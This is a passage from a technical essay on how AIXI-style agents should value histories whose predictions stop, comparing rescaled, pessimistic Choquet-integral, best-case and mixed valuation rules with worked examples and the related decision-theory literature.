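The program writes endless output exactly when the answer is yes. Leike and Hutter then build a universal machine that runs this program when given one particular input of $n+2$ bits. The machine's other programs come in pairs of equal length, and the two programs in each pair write the same output with zeros and ones swapped.

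The paired programs contribute equally to the probabilities of the string $1\ldots10$, with $n+1$ ones, and its mirror image $0\ldots01$. If the answer is no, the special program drops out of the measure mixture and the two strings have the same probability. If the answer is yes, their probabilities differ by $2^{-(n+2)}$. A program whose estimates of both probabilities converged would eventually settle on the right answer to every such question, which is impossible.

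### Whether any rescaling is the right one

Wyeth and Hutter object that there seems to be no canonical way to redistribute the missing probability. A small example shows how far the methods can differ. Two hypotheses each have weight 1/2. Under the first, the history has a 20 per cent chance of continuing with a single 1 and then ending, and otherwise ends at once. The second predicts 0s forever. The mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.1 and 0 a probability of 0.5, so 0.4 is missing.

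| Method | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|
| Keep only endless output, then rescale | 0 |
| Rescale the mixture's predictions (Solomonoff) | 1/6 |
| Split the missing probability equally between the symbols | 0.3 |
| Rescale each hypothesis, then mix them | 0.5 |

When $M(\epsilon)=1$, none of these methods reduces the contribution of any computable measure to the universal prior, so each resulting predictor still learns every computable measure. We therefore can't use the learning guarantee to choose among the methods.

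Solomonoff's method is the only one that makes the predictions add up to 1 while preserving the ratios between them. This would be a good reason to choose it if a hypothesis that stops gave no information about what comes next. That seems plausible for a program stuck in a search, but much less so for the risky-action environment, where the chance of stopping is part of the description of action 2.

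Sterkenburg raises another objection by asking why, if we accept a prior that is merely limit computable, we don't mix all the limit-computable measures. His own chapter suggests an answer. Putnam's argument also applies at this level and shows that such a mixture would not be limit computable, whereas $M_{\text{norm}}$ is. This answer helps only those who want a prior that programs can approximate in the limit.

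Wyeth and Hutter allow that someone may yet find a philosophically justified normalisation. For an agent, this would require a reason why a plan's value should not depend on its chance of ending the history. The argument that works for a forecaster, that only forecasts with an outcome need a score, does not provide one.

### Taking the same risk again and again

As long as percepts keep arriving, AIXI's beliefs tend to drift towards the normalised environment, in which its current course is safe. A rescaled agent plans as if it were in that environment from the first step, before it has survived any steps. It also assumes that it will survive actions it has never tried. The recursive agent beside the cliff may always treat jumping as dangerous, but the rescaled agent ignores that danger as soon as any hypothesis predicts a percept after the jump.

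In the risky-action environment, the rescaled agent takes action 2 at every step, and before each step it reaches, it values its plan at 2. Its expected discounted reward is actually 2/3, while the safe policy would have earned 1. Its chance of completing 20 steps is less than one in a million.

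## Treating the missing future as unknown and assuming the worst

An agent that rescales its predictions fills the gap in them with a single forecast, based on the continuations it does predict. Wyeth and Hutter propose considering every forecast that could fill the gap, and valuing each plan by the forecast under which it does worst. This rule doesn't require the agent to rescale its predictions or assume that its history will end.

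### A set of distributions in place of one

In the earlier binary example, the semimeasure gives probability 1/4 to the sequences that begin with 0 and 1/4 to those that begin with 1, so 1/2 is missing. If the missing half means that the next symbol is partly unknown, the probability of a 0 could be anything from 1/4 to 3/4, depending on how much of that half is assigned to 0.

The credal set of a semimeasure $\nu$ contains every ordinary probability measure on infinite sequences that respects these lower bounds:

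$$C(\nu) \;=\; \{\,p : p(x) \ge \nu(x) \text{ for every finite string } x\,\}.$$

We can build every member of the set from the measure $P$, under which each finite string $x$ has a probability equal to the loss at $x$. We keep the probabilities of the infinite sequences and spread the probability of each finite string $x$ in any way we like over infinite sequences that begin with $x$. Probability lost after 01, for example, must go to sequences that begin with 01, but anything may follow the 01. A proper measure has no loss to spread, so its credal set has only one member.

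The essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* describes an imaginary, malevolent opponent called Murphy, who spreads the missing probability to make the agent's expected utility as low as possible. A Bayesian would instead take a weighted average of the distributions in the set, which would give a single distribution again.

In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, Levin (2026) describes every semimeasure as the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of the set of measures that are at least as large. Levin uses this fact to develop a theory of randomness and information, and Wyeth and Hutter apply the same idea to an agent's decisions.

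### The Choquet integral

To find the lowest expectation, we don't have to search the whole credal set. A formula called the Choquet integral gives it directly.

The formula starts from another way to write an ordinary expectation. For a quantity $f$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_p f \;=\; \int_0^\infty p(f \ge b)\, db .$$

Suppose $f$ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The probability that $f$ is at least $b$ is 1 for $b$ up to 1, and 1/2 for $b$ between 1 and 3. The area under this curve is $1 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 = 2$, which is the average of 1 and 3.

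The Choquet integral replaces the probability measure $p$ with the semimeasure $\nu$. If $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$ and $f$ is bounded, it is

$$\oint f\,d\nu \;=\; \int_0^\infty \nu(f\ge b)\,db \;+\; \int_{-\infty}^0 \bigl[\nu(f\ge b) - 1\bigr]\,db .$$

The second term handles negative values of $f$. We evaluate $\nu(f \ge b)$ using the earlier extension of $\nu$ to sets of infinite sequences, so the loss at $x$ counts only if $f$ is at least $b$ on every infinite continuation of $x$.

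According to Wakker, Gustave Choquet introduced the integral in 1953–54 to integrate with non-additive measures, and interest in it later revived partly because decision theorists wanted alternatives to expected utility. The integral differs from expected utility in how it values combinations of bets. In the binary example, a bet that pays 1 if the first symbol is 0 and a bet that pays 1 if it is 1 each have a Choquet integral of 1/4. Holding both bets pays 1 whatever happens, so the integral of the combined payment is 1. No single distribution can make both bets do badly, because the worst distribution for one is the best for the other.

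It takes two steps to see why the Choquet integral equals the lowest expectation over the credal set:

1. Every member $p$ gives every set at least the probability that $\nu$ gives it. Thus $p(f\ge b)$ is never below $\nu(f \ge b)$, and the expectation of $f$ under $p$ is never below the integral.
2. Some member comes as close to the integral as we like. We build it by moving the probability lost at each $x$ to a continuation of $x$ where $f$ takes its lowest value, or nearly its lowest value if there is no exact minimum.

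### Every ending is worth its worst continuation

The second step also gives the utility of a finite history. For a non-negative function $f$ on infinite sequences, let

$$\underline{f}(x) \;=\; \inf\{f(\omega) : \omega \text{ is an infinite sequence that begins with } x\},$$

and let $\underline{f}(\omega) = f(\omega)$ for every infinite sequence $\omega$. Lemma 12 of Wyeth and Hutter states that

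$$\oint f\,d\nu \;=\; \int \underline{f}\,dP .$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expectation over finite and infinite sequences, as in the general value formula for policies. The pessimistic rule therefore fits the same formula as the iterative and recursive rules and differs only in the utility it assigns to a finite history.

The probability $P(x)$ of a finite string $x$ counts towards $\nu(f\ge b)$ exactly when every continuation of $x$ has $f \ge b$, which is the same as $\underline{f}(x)\ge b$. An infinite sequence $\omega$ counts when $f(\omega)\ge b$. So $\nu(f\ge b) = P(\underline{f}\ge b)$ for every $b$, and integrating both sides over $b$ proves the lemma.

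Wyeth and Hutter present the lemma as a special case of known results about non-additive measures. *Additive Representation of Non-Additive Measures and the Choquet Integral* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1992) shows that for a broad class of such measures, the Choquet integral is an average of minima. Gilboa and Schmeidler represent a non-additive measure by an ordinary measure on a larger space, whose points are events. For a semimeasure, the extra points are the finite strings, and each string stands for the event that the sequence begins with it. In a separate paper, they extended some of their representations from finite to infinite spaces, an extension that an agent with endless histories needs.

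The rule also applies to utilities other than rewards. Suppose the utility is 1 if a parcel arrives at some time and 0 otherwise. A finite history in which the parcel has already arrived is worth 1, because no continuation can undo the delivery. Any other finite history is worth 0, because the parcel might never come. If the utility is 1 when an alarm never sounds and 0 otherwise, every finite history is worth 0, because the alarm either has already sounded or could still sound later.

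The worst-case rule never values an ending below the worst continuation, so it can't produce the iterative rule's odd results. If rewards are never negative, a reward of 1 that the agent has already received still counts in every continuation, so an ending can't cancel it.

Wyeth and Hutter take the infimum over all infinite histories that begin with $x$, including those in which the agent departs from its policy. This matters when the utility depends on the agent's actions. Suppose an agent loses utility whenever it presses a certain button, and its policy is never to press it. If the history ends early, the rule still values the future as if the agent pressed the button at every step. Including these histories makes no difference if the utility depends only on rewards and the worst rewards can follow any action.

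The measure $P$ for a weighted sum of semimeasures is the weighted sum of their measures, so by Lemma 12 the pessimistic value of a plan under a mixture of hypotheses is the weighted average of its pessimistic values under each hypothesis. A hypothesis that predicts an ending keeps its full weight. The agent beside the cliff jumped under rescaling, but under this rule it stays put if the lowest possible reward is 0, because jumping is then worth only one millionth.

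### When the rule gives the recursive value

Now let the utility be the discounted return, with weights that add up to 1, and let $r_{\min}$ be the lowest possible reward. After a history $x$ with $n$ complete steps, the worst continuation pays $r_{\min}$ at every later step, so

$$\underline{u}(x) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma_k r_k \;+\; r_{\min}\sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

If $r_{\min}=0$, the second sum disappears, leaving the recursive rule's utility. This is Theorem 11 of Wyeth and Hutter, who prove it for a finite set of non-negative rewards that contains 0. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* had listed defining integration for semimeasures as an open problem, and suggested that the definition should reproduce the recursive value of a reward sum.

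Someone who treats missing probability as ignorance can therefore use the standard value function without believing that the history will end. The zeros after the ending then stand for the worst future consistent with their beliefs.

For other reward ranges, we can write the pessimistic value as a correction to the recursive one. An ending after $n$ steps adds $r_{\min}$ times the discount weight of all later steps. Taking expectations gives

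$$V^\pi_{\text{pess}} \;=\; V^\pi_{\text{rec}} + r_{\min}\,(1 - D^\pi),$$

where $D^\pi$ is the total discount weight of the steps that the agent can expect to complete under the policy $\pi$. If $r_{\min}$ is positive, the pessimistic value is higher than the recursive one whenever some probability is missing. If $r_{\min}$ is negative, it is lower.

### When the risky policy wins, 4/3 to 1

The risky-action environment doesn't satisfy the conditions of Theorem 11 if we take its possible rewards to be 1 and 2. Wyeth and Hutter note that the Choquet integral for the risky policy is then higher than the recursive value of 2/3. The difference is large enough to change the agent's choice.

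Under policy B, which always takes action 2, every completed step pays 2. If the history stops after $n$ steps, the worst continuation pays 1 at every later step. With the discount weights $2^{-t}$, the finite history $x_n$ is worth

$$\underline{u}(x_n) \;=\; 2\,(1-2^{-n}) + 2^{-n} \;=\; 2 - 2^{-n}.$$

The table compares this with the case where 0 is also a possible reward.

| Complete steps $n$ | Probability of ending here | Worth if the possible rewards are 1 and 2 | Worth if 0 is also possible |
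|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 7/4 | 3/2 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 15/8 | 7/4 |

Multiplying each worth by its probability and adding up the products gives 4/3 in the first case:

$$V^B \;=\; \sum_{n=0}^\infty 2^{-(n+1)}\,(2-2^{-n}) \;=\; 2 - \sum_{n=0}^\infty 2^{-(2n+1)} \;=\; 2-\tfrac23 \;=\; \tfrac43 .$$

The Choquet formula gives the same figure without the finite histories. Every infinite history returns at least 1, which contributes an area of 1. For $b$ between 1 and 3/2, a return of at least $b$ is guaranteed only if the first step succeeds. This has probability 1/2, so the layer contributes $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. The next layer, from 3/2 to 7/4, requires two successes and contributes 1/16. The total is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \cdots = \tfrac43$.

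Policy A, which always takes the safe action, is worth 1 because it loses no probability. The agent therefore prefers policy B when the possible rewards are 1 and 2. If a reward of 0 is also possible, the value of policy B falls to 2/3, and the agent chooses policy A.

The agent takes the risk in the first case because an ending leaves it no worse off than the safe policy would. Even the worst future after an ending yields 1 at every step, the same as the safe policy. If action 2 succeeds with probability $q$, policy B is worth $2/(2-q)$, which is above 1 for every positive $q$. Even a pessimistic agent would therefore take the risk for a one-in-a-million chance of success, where policy B is worth about 1.0000005.

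More generally, if the lowest possible reward is $m$, policy B is worth $\tfrac23(1+m)$. The agent chooses policy B when $m$ is above 1/2 and the safe policy when it is below. With $m=-10$, policy B is worth $-6$, although the only reward action 2 ever gives in this environment is 2.

The result thus depends heavily on the lowest possible reward, which the environment doesn't determine. In both columns of the table, the agent has the same beliefs about what reward each action gives and how often percepts stop. The columns differ only in whether the designer's list of possible rewards includes a 0 that neither action ever gives. For a robot whose sensor reports rewards between 0 and 255, the hardware determines the list. But when the reward scale is only a mathematical convention, the designer has to decide what the worst possible reward is.

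The rule also needs such a minimum. If rewards can be arbitrarily low, the worst continuation of every finite history is infinitely bad, so every policy with any chance of an ending has a value of minus infinity. AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop, so every policy would have this value and AIXI would have no reason to prefer one to another.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Under the recursive rule, adding a constant to every reward could change which policy is best. The pessimistic rule removes this problem. If we add $c$ to every reward, the return of every infinite history rises by $c$, because the discount weights add up to 1. The return of a finite history under its worst continuation therefore also rises by $c$. Every policy's value then rises by $c$, so the ranking stays the same.

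The table shows the effect in the risky-action environment. In the last two columns, the list of possible rewards shifts together with the rewards.

| Constant $c$ | Policy A, both rules | Policy B, recursive | Policy B, pessimistic, from rewards 1 and 2 | Policy B, pessimistic, from rewards 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 7/3 | 5/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| $-3/4$ | 1/4 | 5/12 | 7/12 | $-1/12$ |
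| $-3$ | $-2$ | $-1/3$ | $-5/3$ | $-7/3$ |

The recursive agent switches from A to B as the constant falls. The pessimistic agent always prefers B by 1/3 if the original rewards are 1 and 2, and always prefers A by 1/3 if they also include 0.

This invariance is a general property of Choquet integrals. Schmeidler (1986), in *Integral representation without additivity*, characterises them by a condition on sums. The integral of $f+g$ must equal the integral of $f$ plus the integral of $g$ whenever the two functions never move in opposite directions, that is, whenever

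$$(f(s)-f(t))\,(g(s)-g(t)) \;\ge\; 0 \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } t.$$

Mathematicians call such functions comonotonic. A constant never changes, so it is comonotonic with every function. Adding a constant to the return therefore adds the same constant to the integral. The opposite bets on the first symbol are not comonotonic, because one wins exactly when the other doesn't.

The pessimistic rule also removes the agent's preference for ending its history when rewards are negative. The recursive agent ended its history rather than accept a sequence worth $-0.25$, a reward of $-1$ followed by 0.5 forever. If $-1$ is the lowest possible reward, the pessimistic rule values the ending at $-1$, so the agent continues.

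The invariance holds only if the designer shifts the list of possible rewards too. Suppose the list stays fixed at all numbers from 0 to 10 while the rewards for the two actions change from 1 and 2 to 0.25 and 1.25. An ending still adds nothing, so the pessimistic agent switches to policy B, as the recursive agent does. This is reasonable because a safe reward of 0.25 is closer to the worst possible outcome than a safe reward of 1, so the agent has less to lose.

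### What the agent believes after the first percept

Once a percept arrives, an agent with a credal set has to decide what to do with probability that went missing earlier. Suppose the first symbol in the binary example is 0. The semimeasure then gives a second 0 the probability $\tfrac18/\tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, with nothing missing. But one member of the original credal set puts the whole missing half on sequences that begin with 00. Under that member, the probability of a second 0 is

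$$\frac{1/8+1/2}{1/4+1/2} \;=\; \frac56 .$$

Another member puts the missing half on sequences that begin with 01 and gives a probability of 1/6. So an agent that updated every member separately would be very unsure about the second symbol, while an agent that updated only the semimeasure would treat it as a fair coin.

The choice affects whether the agent keeps to its plans. Suppose that if the first symbol is 0, the agent can take either a sure 0.4 or a bet that pays 1 if the second symbol is 0. If the first symbol is 1, it receives nothing. Before the first symbol, the plan to bet has a Choquet integral of 1/8 and the plan to take the sure payment has $0.4\times\tfrac14 = 0.1$, so the agent plans to bet. If it updates every member after seeing a 0, the bet's lowest expectation is 1/6, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0.4.

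Updating the semimeasure avoids this reversal, because the bet is then worth 1/2. This update is the same as conditioning $P$ on all the histories, finite and infinite, that begin with what the agent has seen. The utility of histories that ended earlier doesn't depend on what the agent would have done later, so they can't change the ranking of its remaining options. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this kind of update "optimistic". A pessimistic agent that wants to keep to its plans must therefore discard its ignorance about earlier steps when it updates.

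### Approximating the value from below

A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove in Theorem 16 that if the environment, the policy and a non-negative utility function $u$ on infinite histories are all lower semicomputable, then so is the policy's pessimistic value. The best value that any policy can achieve in the environment is also lower semicomputable.

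If endings can have arbitrary utilities, more running time can lower the estimated value. This happens when a program that seemed to have stopped at $x$ writes another symbol $a$, and $xa$ has a lower utility than $x$. The pessimistic rule prevents this because the continuations of $xa$ are a subset of the continuations of $x$, and the worst case over a subset can't be worse.

The proof has three steps:

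1. A program can approximate the worst-case utility $\underline{u}(x)$ from below. It searches for a finite depth at which every continuation of $x$ has a confirmed utility above some number $q$. If the worst case exceeds $q$, such a depth exists by Kőnig's lemma, which states that an infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point has an infinite path. (If the search never succeeded, the unconfirmed continuations would form such a tree, and its infinite path would be a history with a utility of $q$ or less.)
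2. For each $n$, the program replaces the utility of an infinite history with the utility that its first $n$ steps already guarantee. The Choquet integral of this simpler function is a sum of probabilities $\nu^\pi(x)$ with positive weights. It involves no subtraction, so lower bounds on the probabilities give a lower bound on the integral. As $n$ grows, these integrals rise to the true value.
3. To find the best achievable value, the program does this for every deterministic plan of $n$ steps and keeps the highest lower bound it has found. With finitely many actions and percepts, there are only finitely many such plans for each $n$.

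The parcel utility satisfies the conditions on the utility function, since a program can start at 0 and change to 1 when the parcel arrives. The alarm utility doesn't, because no finite history rules out a later alarm. Its pessimistic value is the probability that the history continues forever without an alarm, which raises the same question that made the iterative rule so hard to approximate.

Wyeth and Hutter also need the utility to be continuous, which means roughly that sufficiently distant events make almost no difference. Lower semicomputability does not imply continuity, although they state in their theorem that it does. In one of their own examples, an agent receives a single undiscounted reward, $1-1/t$, at the step $t$ when it first takes action 1. A program can approximate this utility from below by starting at 0 and waiting for the action. Yet no policy is optimal, because waiting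 one more step always gives a higher reward. The supremum of the achievable values is 1, and a program can still approach it from below, so the error affects only whether some policy reaches it. Discounted returns with bounded rewards are continuous, so they avoid the problem.

Writing fuller proofs might have revealed this. The paper gives only a proof idea for Theorem 16 and takes several other results from the literature on non-additive measures. Wyeth has said a more complete journal version will follow, but the paper's online record lists only the version in the proceedings of the 2025 conference on artificial general intelligence.

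When the minimum reward is 0, the theorem adds little, because the pessimistic value equals the recursive value, which was already known to have this property. The theorem is more useful for other reward ranges, as in the earlier environment that pays $-1$ once and then 0 forever if a program $q$ halts, and otherwise sends no percept. No program could approximate its recursive value from below in general. The pessimistic value is $-1/2$ if $q$ halts and $-1$ if it doesn't, because the worst continuation pays $-1$ forever. A program can approximate this value from below by starting at $-1$ and raising its estimate to $-1/2$ if $q$ halts. Adding 1 to every reward makes this environment satisfy the theorem's conditions without changing the agent's choices.

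A lower bound on the best value still isn't enough for the agent to choose an action. Suppose that after a day of computation, the lower bounds for two actions are 0.4 and 0.5. The first may later rise to 0.6, and no program can determine in general when the bounds have stopped rising. After the first step, the value is a ratio, like the mixture's predictions, so it is only limit computable.

Leike and Hutter had already constructed a limit-computable policy that is nearly optimal under the recursive rule, and Theorem 16 doesn't improve on that for ordinary rewards. Leike and Hutter's argument should extend to the wider class of continuous utilities, although Wyeth and Hutter don't prove this. The difficulty of computing exactly optimal behaviour is still unsettled. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* lists sharp bounds for AIXI as an open problem and describes serious gaps in the known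 bounds.

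## Whether ignorance justifies assuming the worst

An agent can accept that its beliefs don't predict the whole future without planning for the worst case. A credal set, the set of all probability distributions consistent with the agent's beliefs, only describes what the agent doesn't know. Ranking plans by their lowest expected value over that set requires a separate justification.

### What the axioms for max-min choice assume

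Decision theorists call the worst-case rule max-min expected utility, because the agent maximises a minimum. The best-known argument for it, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986), starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer urn A to urn B. No single probability of drawing red from urn B fits these choices, because if both colours are equally good bets, each must have probability 1/2, and then urn B should be as good as urn A.

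The worst-case rule explains the preference for urn A. For someone who considers every proportion possible in urn B, the lowest chance of winning is 1/2 with urn A and 0 with urn B.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent follows the max-min rule, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions, exactly when its preferences satisfy five axioms. Three of these are common in decision theory: the agent can rank all its options without cycles, its preferences are continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The other two are more specific:

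- Certainty-independence: if the agent mixes two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, its preference between them doesn't change.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two options, a lottery between them is at least as good as either.

The pessimism comes from the uncertainty aversion axiom. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to bet on red or black from urn B. This lottery wins with probability 1/2 whatever the urn contains, so it is a hedge against ignorance. An agent that satisfies the axiom must like the hedge at least as much as the bets. An agent that assumed the best about urn B would treat each bet as a sure win and like the hedge less. It would violate this axiom but satisfy the other four. The theorem therefore shows what a pessimist is committed to, but it gives an optimist no independent reason to become a pessimist.

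The axioms also don't determine how large the set of distributions should be. A set with a single member satisfies all five, so a forecaster that rescales its predictions and bets according to the rescaled values satisfies them too. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the set can be smaller than the full credal set of a non-additive belief. An agent with a semimeasure may use the whole credal set, but the axioms don't require it to.

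Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability gives even less support to a complete worst-case ranking. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit the term "credal set" to Isaac Levi and the general theory built around such sets to Walley. One of the theory's basic notions is the desirable gamble. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines a gamble as marginally desirable if its expected gain is nonnegative even under the worst distribution in the set.

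We can apply this test to the risky-action environment, where policy A safely earns 1 at every step and policy B earns 2 but risks ending the history each time. If 0 is a possible reward, policy B is worth anything from 2/3 to 2, depending on how the missing probability is spread. Switching from A to B could lose 1/3, and switching from B to A could lose 1, so neither switch is desirable. A max-min agent must still choose A, but someone who accepts Walley's account of ignorance can regard the choice as open.

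### What an agent can guarantee

Another defence of assuming the worst is that an agent can guarantee itself at least the worst-case value. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces infra-Bayesianism, developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, as a theory of agents whose true environment may lie outside the hypotheses they can consider. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment. The agent can put ordinary weights on several such hypotheses, but it assumes the worst about whatever each one leaves open. Pessimistic AIXI likewise averages over programs by weight and assumes the worst wherever a program stops.

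Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove a guarantee for agents of this kind. The agent makes $T$ decisions in a row. In each round it picks an action, sees an observation, and computes a reward between 0 and 1 by a known formula. A model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a closed, convex set $M(a)$ of distributions over observations. Nature may choose any distribution from that set, may choose differently each time, and may react to everything the agent has done. The agent doesn't know $M$, only a class of models that contains it. Its regret is

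$$T\cdot \max_a \min_{p\in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_p[r] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr],$$

which compares its expected total reward with what it could have guaranteed if it had known $M$ from the start.

Whether the agent can keep this regret small depends on what Appel and Kosoy call the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward the agent may be losing because it can't yet tell some models apart from its current estimate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of the tolerance for estimation error, and a good enough estimator exists, regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1, so the average loss per round goes to zero. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm achieves such a bound. Appel and Kosoy show that regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ in two special cases, including repeated episodes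 in an environment with finitely many states.

Suppose the true model implies only that action 1 gives an average reward of at least 0.7 and action 2 gives between 0.2 and 1. The guarantee is then 0.7 per round. If action 2 always gives 0.9, an agent that never tries it still has no regret by this definition. But if the class also contains the more informative model "action 2 gives at least 0.9", which is also true, an agent with low regret on every model in the class must come close to 0.9.

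The theorem therefore gives max-min choice an advantage over best-case choice. If the environment may do anything the agent's model allows, the agent can learn to earn the worst-case value, but it cannot guarantee the best-case value. An agent that needs a guarantee has a reason to be pessimistic, though the theorem doesn't settle whether AIXI needs one.

AIXI's situation also differs from the one in the theorem. Appel and Kosoy's agent gets the same set of actions in every round, so it loses one round to an early mistake and learns something from it. AIXI has a single history, in which one action may close off all later options, and once that history ends, there are no more rounds in which to make up the loss. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient. Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear,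 but they show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for them.

Partial knowledge doesn't always favour pessimism either. *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth's informal essay, mentions sequences that are partly adversarial. For example, every second bit might copy the bit before it while the other bits are arbitrary. No computable distribution need describe the whole sequence, and such cases motivate infra-Bayesianism. According to the essay, the normalised universal prior can learn to predict selected bits in such a sequence, while the unnormalised one fails. Giving the missing probability to the programs that still make predictions helps in this case.

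### Computability as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter showed that a program can approximate the worst-case value from below. Wyeth has suggested that such results are some evidence that pessimism is a natural response to ignorance, since most other ways of valuing an ending can't be approximated this way.

However, just as a program can approximate the worst-case value of a plan from below, it can approximate the best-case value from above. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount weights add up to 1, the best-case value is 1 minus the worst-case value computed with each reward $r$ replaced by $1-r$, so a lower bound on that worst-case value gives an upper bound on the best-case value. Computability is thus a reason to prefer either extreme to the rules in between, but not to prefer the worst case to the best. In practice, though, an agent that runs out of time can rely on a lower bound,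 whereas an upper bound may be far too high.

Wyeth also argues, tentatively, that AIXI already takes the worst continuation of a history $x$ seriously if $x$ is simple to describe. A short program can behave normally until $x$ has occurred and then always send the percept that leaves the worst prospects. This assumes that a program can compute how bad the worst case is and that the agent's actions don't affect it. Since the program is short, the universal mixture gives it substantial weight. But as Wyeth notes, another short program sends the best percepts after $x$, so the mixture may behave more like a compromise between the extremes. Both programs also keep making predictions, so neither contributes to the missing probability, and we learn little about it from them.

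### Objections to assuming the worst

Wyeth and Hutter concede that treating missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. In the essay, Wyeth goes further and writes that he sees no obvious philosophical reason for it. A reader commenting on the essay defends a milder pessimism, arguing that AIXI is good at steering towards high rewards but can't do so when it can't predict the future. An unpredicted future should therefore turn out about average, which is much worse than the futures AIXI controls. If that is right, an ending should be worth less than a continued plan but more than the worst possible future.

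The rule is also less cautious than its name suggests. The online essay *Knightian uncertainty* (the economist's term for uncertainty without probabilities) shows this with a game. You must choose drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes you face.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,300 (expected gain $3) | win $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% win $99,500 (expected gain $5) | win $10 |

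If you treat the box as unknown and the odds inside the drawers as known, the lowest expectation is $3 for drawer A and $2 for drawer B. The max-min rule therefore picks drawer A, even though it loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100 and drawer B can't lose. This happens because the rule takes the worst case only over the unknown box and averages over the known odds, however likely a loss is. A pessimistic AIXI would do the same with the probabilities that its programs do supply.

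A more damaging objection for AIXI is that the rule's choices depend on the list of possible rewards, as the reversal between policies A and B showed. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 1 at every step or take a single gamble that ends the history at once with probability $p$ and otherwise gives 2 at every step. If the lowest reward on the list is $m$, the gamble is worth $2(1-p)+pm$, and the agent accepts it when $p$ is below $1/(2-m)$. With $m=0$, it accepts risks below one half. If someone adds a reward of $-1000$ to the list, it refuses any risk above one in 1,002, even if no environment it considers ever gives that reward. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser ignores outcomes with probability zero, but a max-min agent can't do so here because it has no probabilities for what happens after its predictions end.

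One can reply that if the hardware fixes the list of possible rewards, an agent that is truly ignorant of what follows an ending has no grounds to exclude any of them. But the result depends on how far that ignorance extends. In the risky-action environment, whenever action 2 gives a reward, the reward is 2. If the agent knows this and is ignorant only of whether percepts will stop, the worst continuation of policy B gives a reward of 2 at every step, so the policy has value 2. The same worst-case rule gives 2/3, 4/3 or 2, depending on whether the agent assumes that a missing reward could be 0, could be as low as 1, or must follow the known rule. The semimeasure doesn't determine which assumption is right.

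### The best case and mixtures of the two

The best-case rule values each ending by its most favourable continuation. In the risky-action environment, where 2 is the highest reward, policy B is then worth 2 and beats the safe policy. A mixed rule, which decision theorists associate with Leonid Hurwicz, gives weight $w$ to the worst case and $1-w$ to the best. If 0 is a possible reward,

$$V^B \;=\; \tfrac23\,w + 2\,(1-w) \;=\; 2-\tfrac43\,w ,$$

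so policy B wins when $w$ is below 3/4. If the possible rewards are only 1 and 2, its value is $2-\tfrac23 w$, and it wins for every $w$.

| Weight $w$ on the worst case | Policy B, rewards 0, 1 and 2 | Policy B, rewards 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (best case) | 2 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 5/3 | 11/6 |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 (worst case) | 2/3 | 4/3 |

For discounted rewards, the mixed rule is equivalent to a death state whose reward at every step is $w$ times the lowest possible reward plus $1-w$ times the highest. If rewards range from 0 to 2, the death state's reward is $2(1-w)$. Choosing $w$ therefore means choosing how good death is for the agent. The mixed rule keeps one advantage of the pessimistic rule. If a designer adds a constant to every possible reward, the death state's reward shifts by the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same.

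Assuming the best also causes problems. An action that is certain to end the history at once is then worth 2, twice as much as the safe policy, so an optimistic agent choosing between the two would end its history. A mixed agent would do the same for any $w$ below 1/2. Optimism also makes the agent's choices depend on the largest reward on the list, even if that reward never occurs. If that reward is 100, a mixed agent prefers policy B unless $w$ is at least 0.995.

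Savage's minimax regret rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish from the one they axiomatise, leads to yet another answer. If the choice is only between policies A and B, and 0 is possible, picking A could mean missing out on a gain of 1, while picking B could mean losing 1/3. An agent that minimises its largest possible regret therefore picks B. This agent is as ignorant as the pessimist and also guards against a bad outcome, but it makes the opposite choice because it judges outcomes by regret.

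### Keeping to a plan after new evidence

A max-min agent that updated only the semimeasure kept to its plan in the earlier binary example, but such an agent doesn't always do so. In that example, each first symbol had probability 1/4. After a 0, the agent could take a sure 0.4 or a bet that paid 1 if the next symbol was also 0. A first symbol of 1 paid nothing, and the agent planned to bet after a 0.

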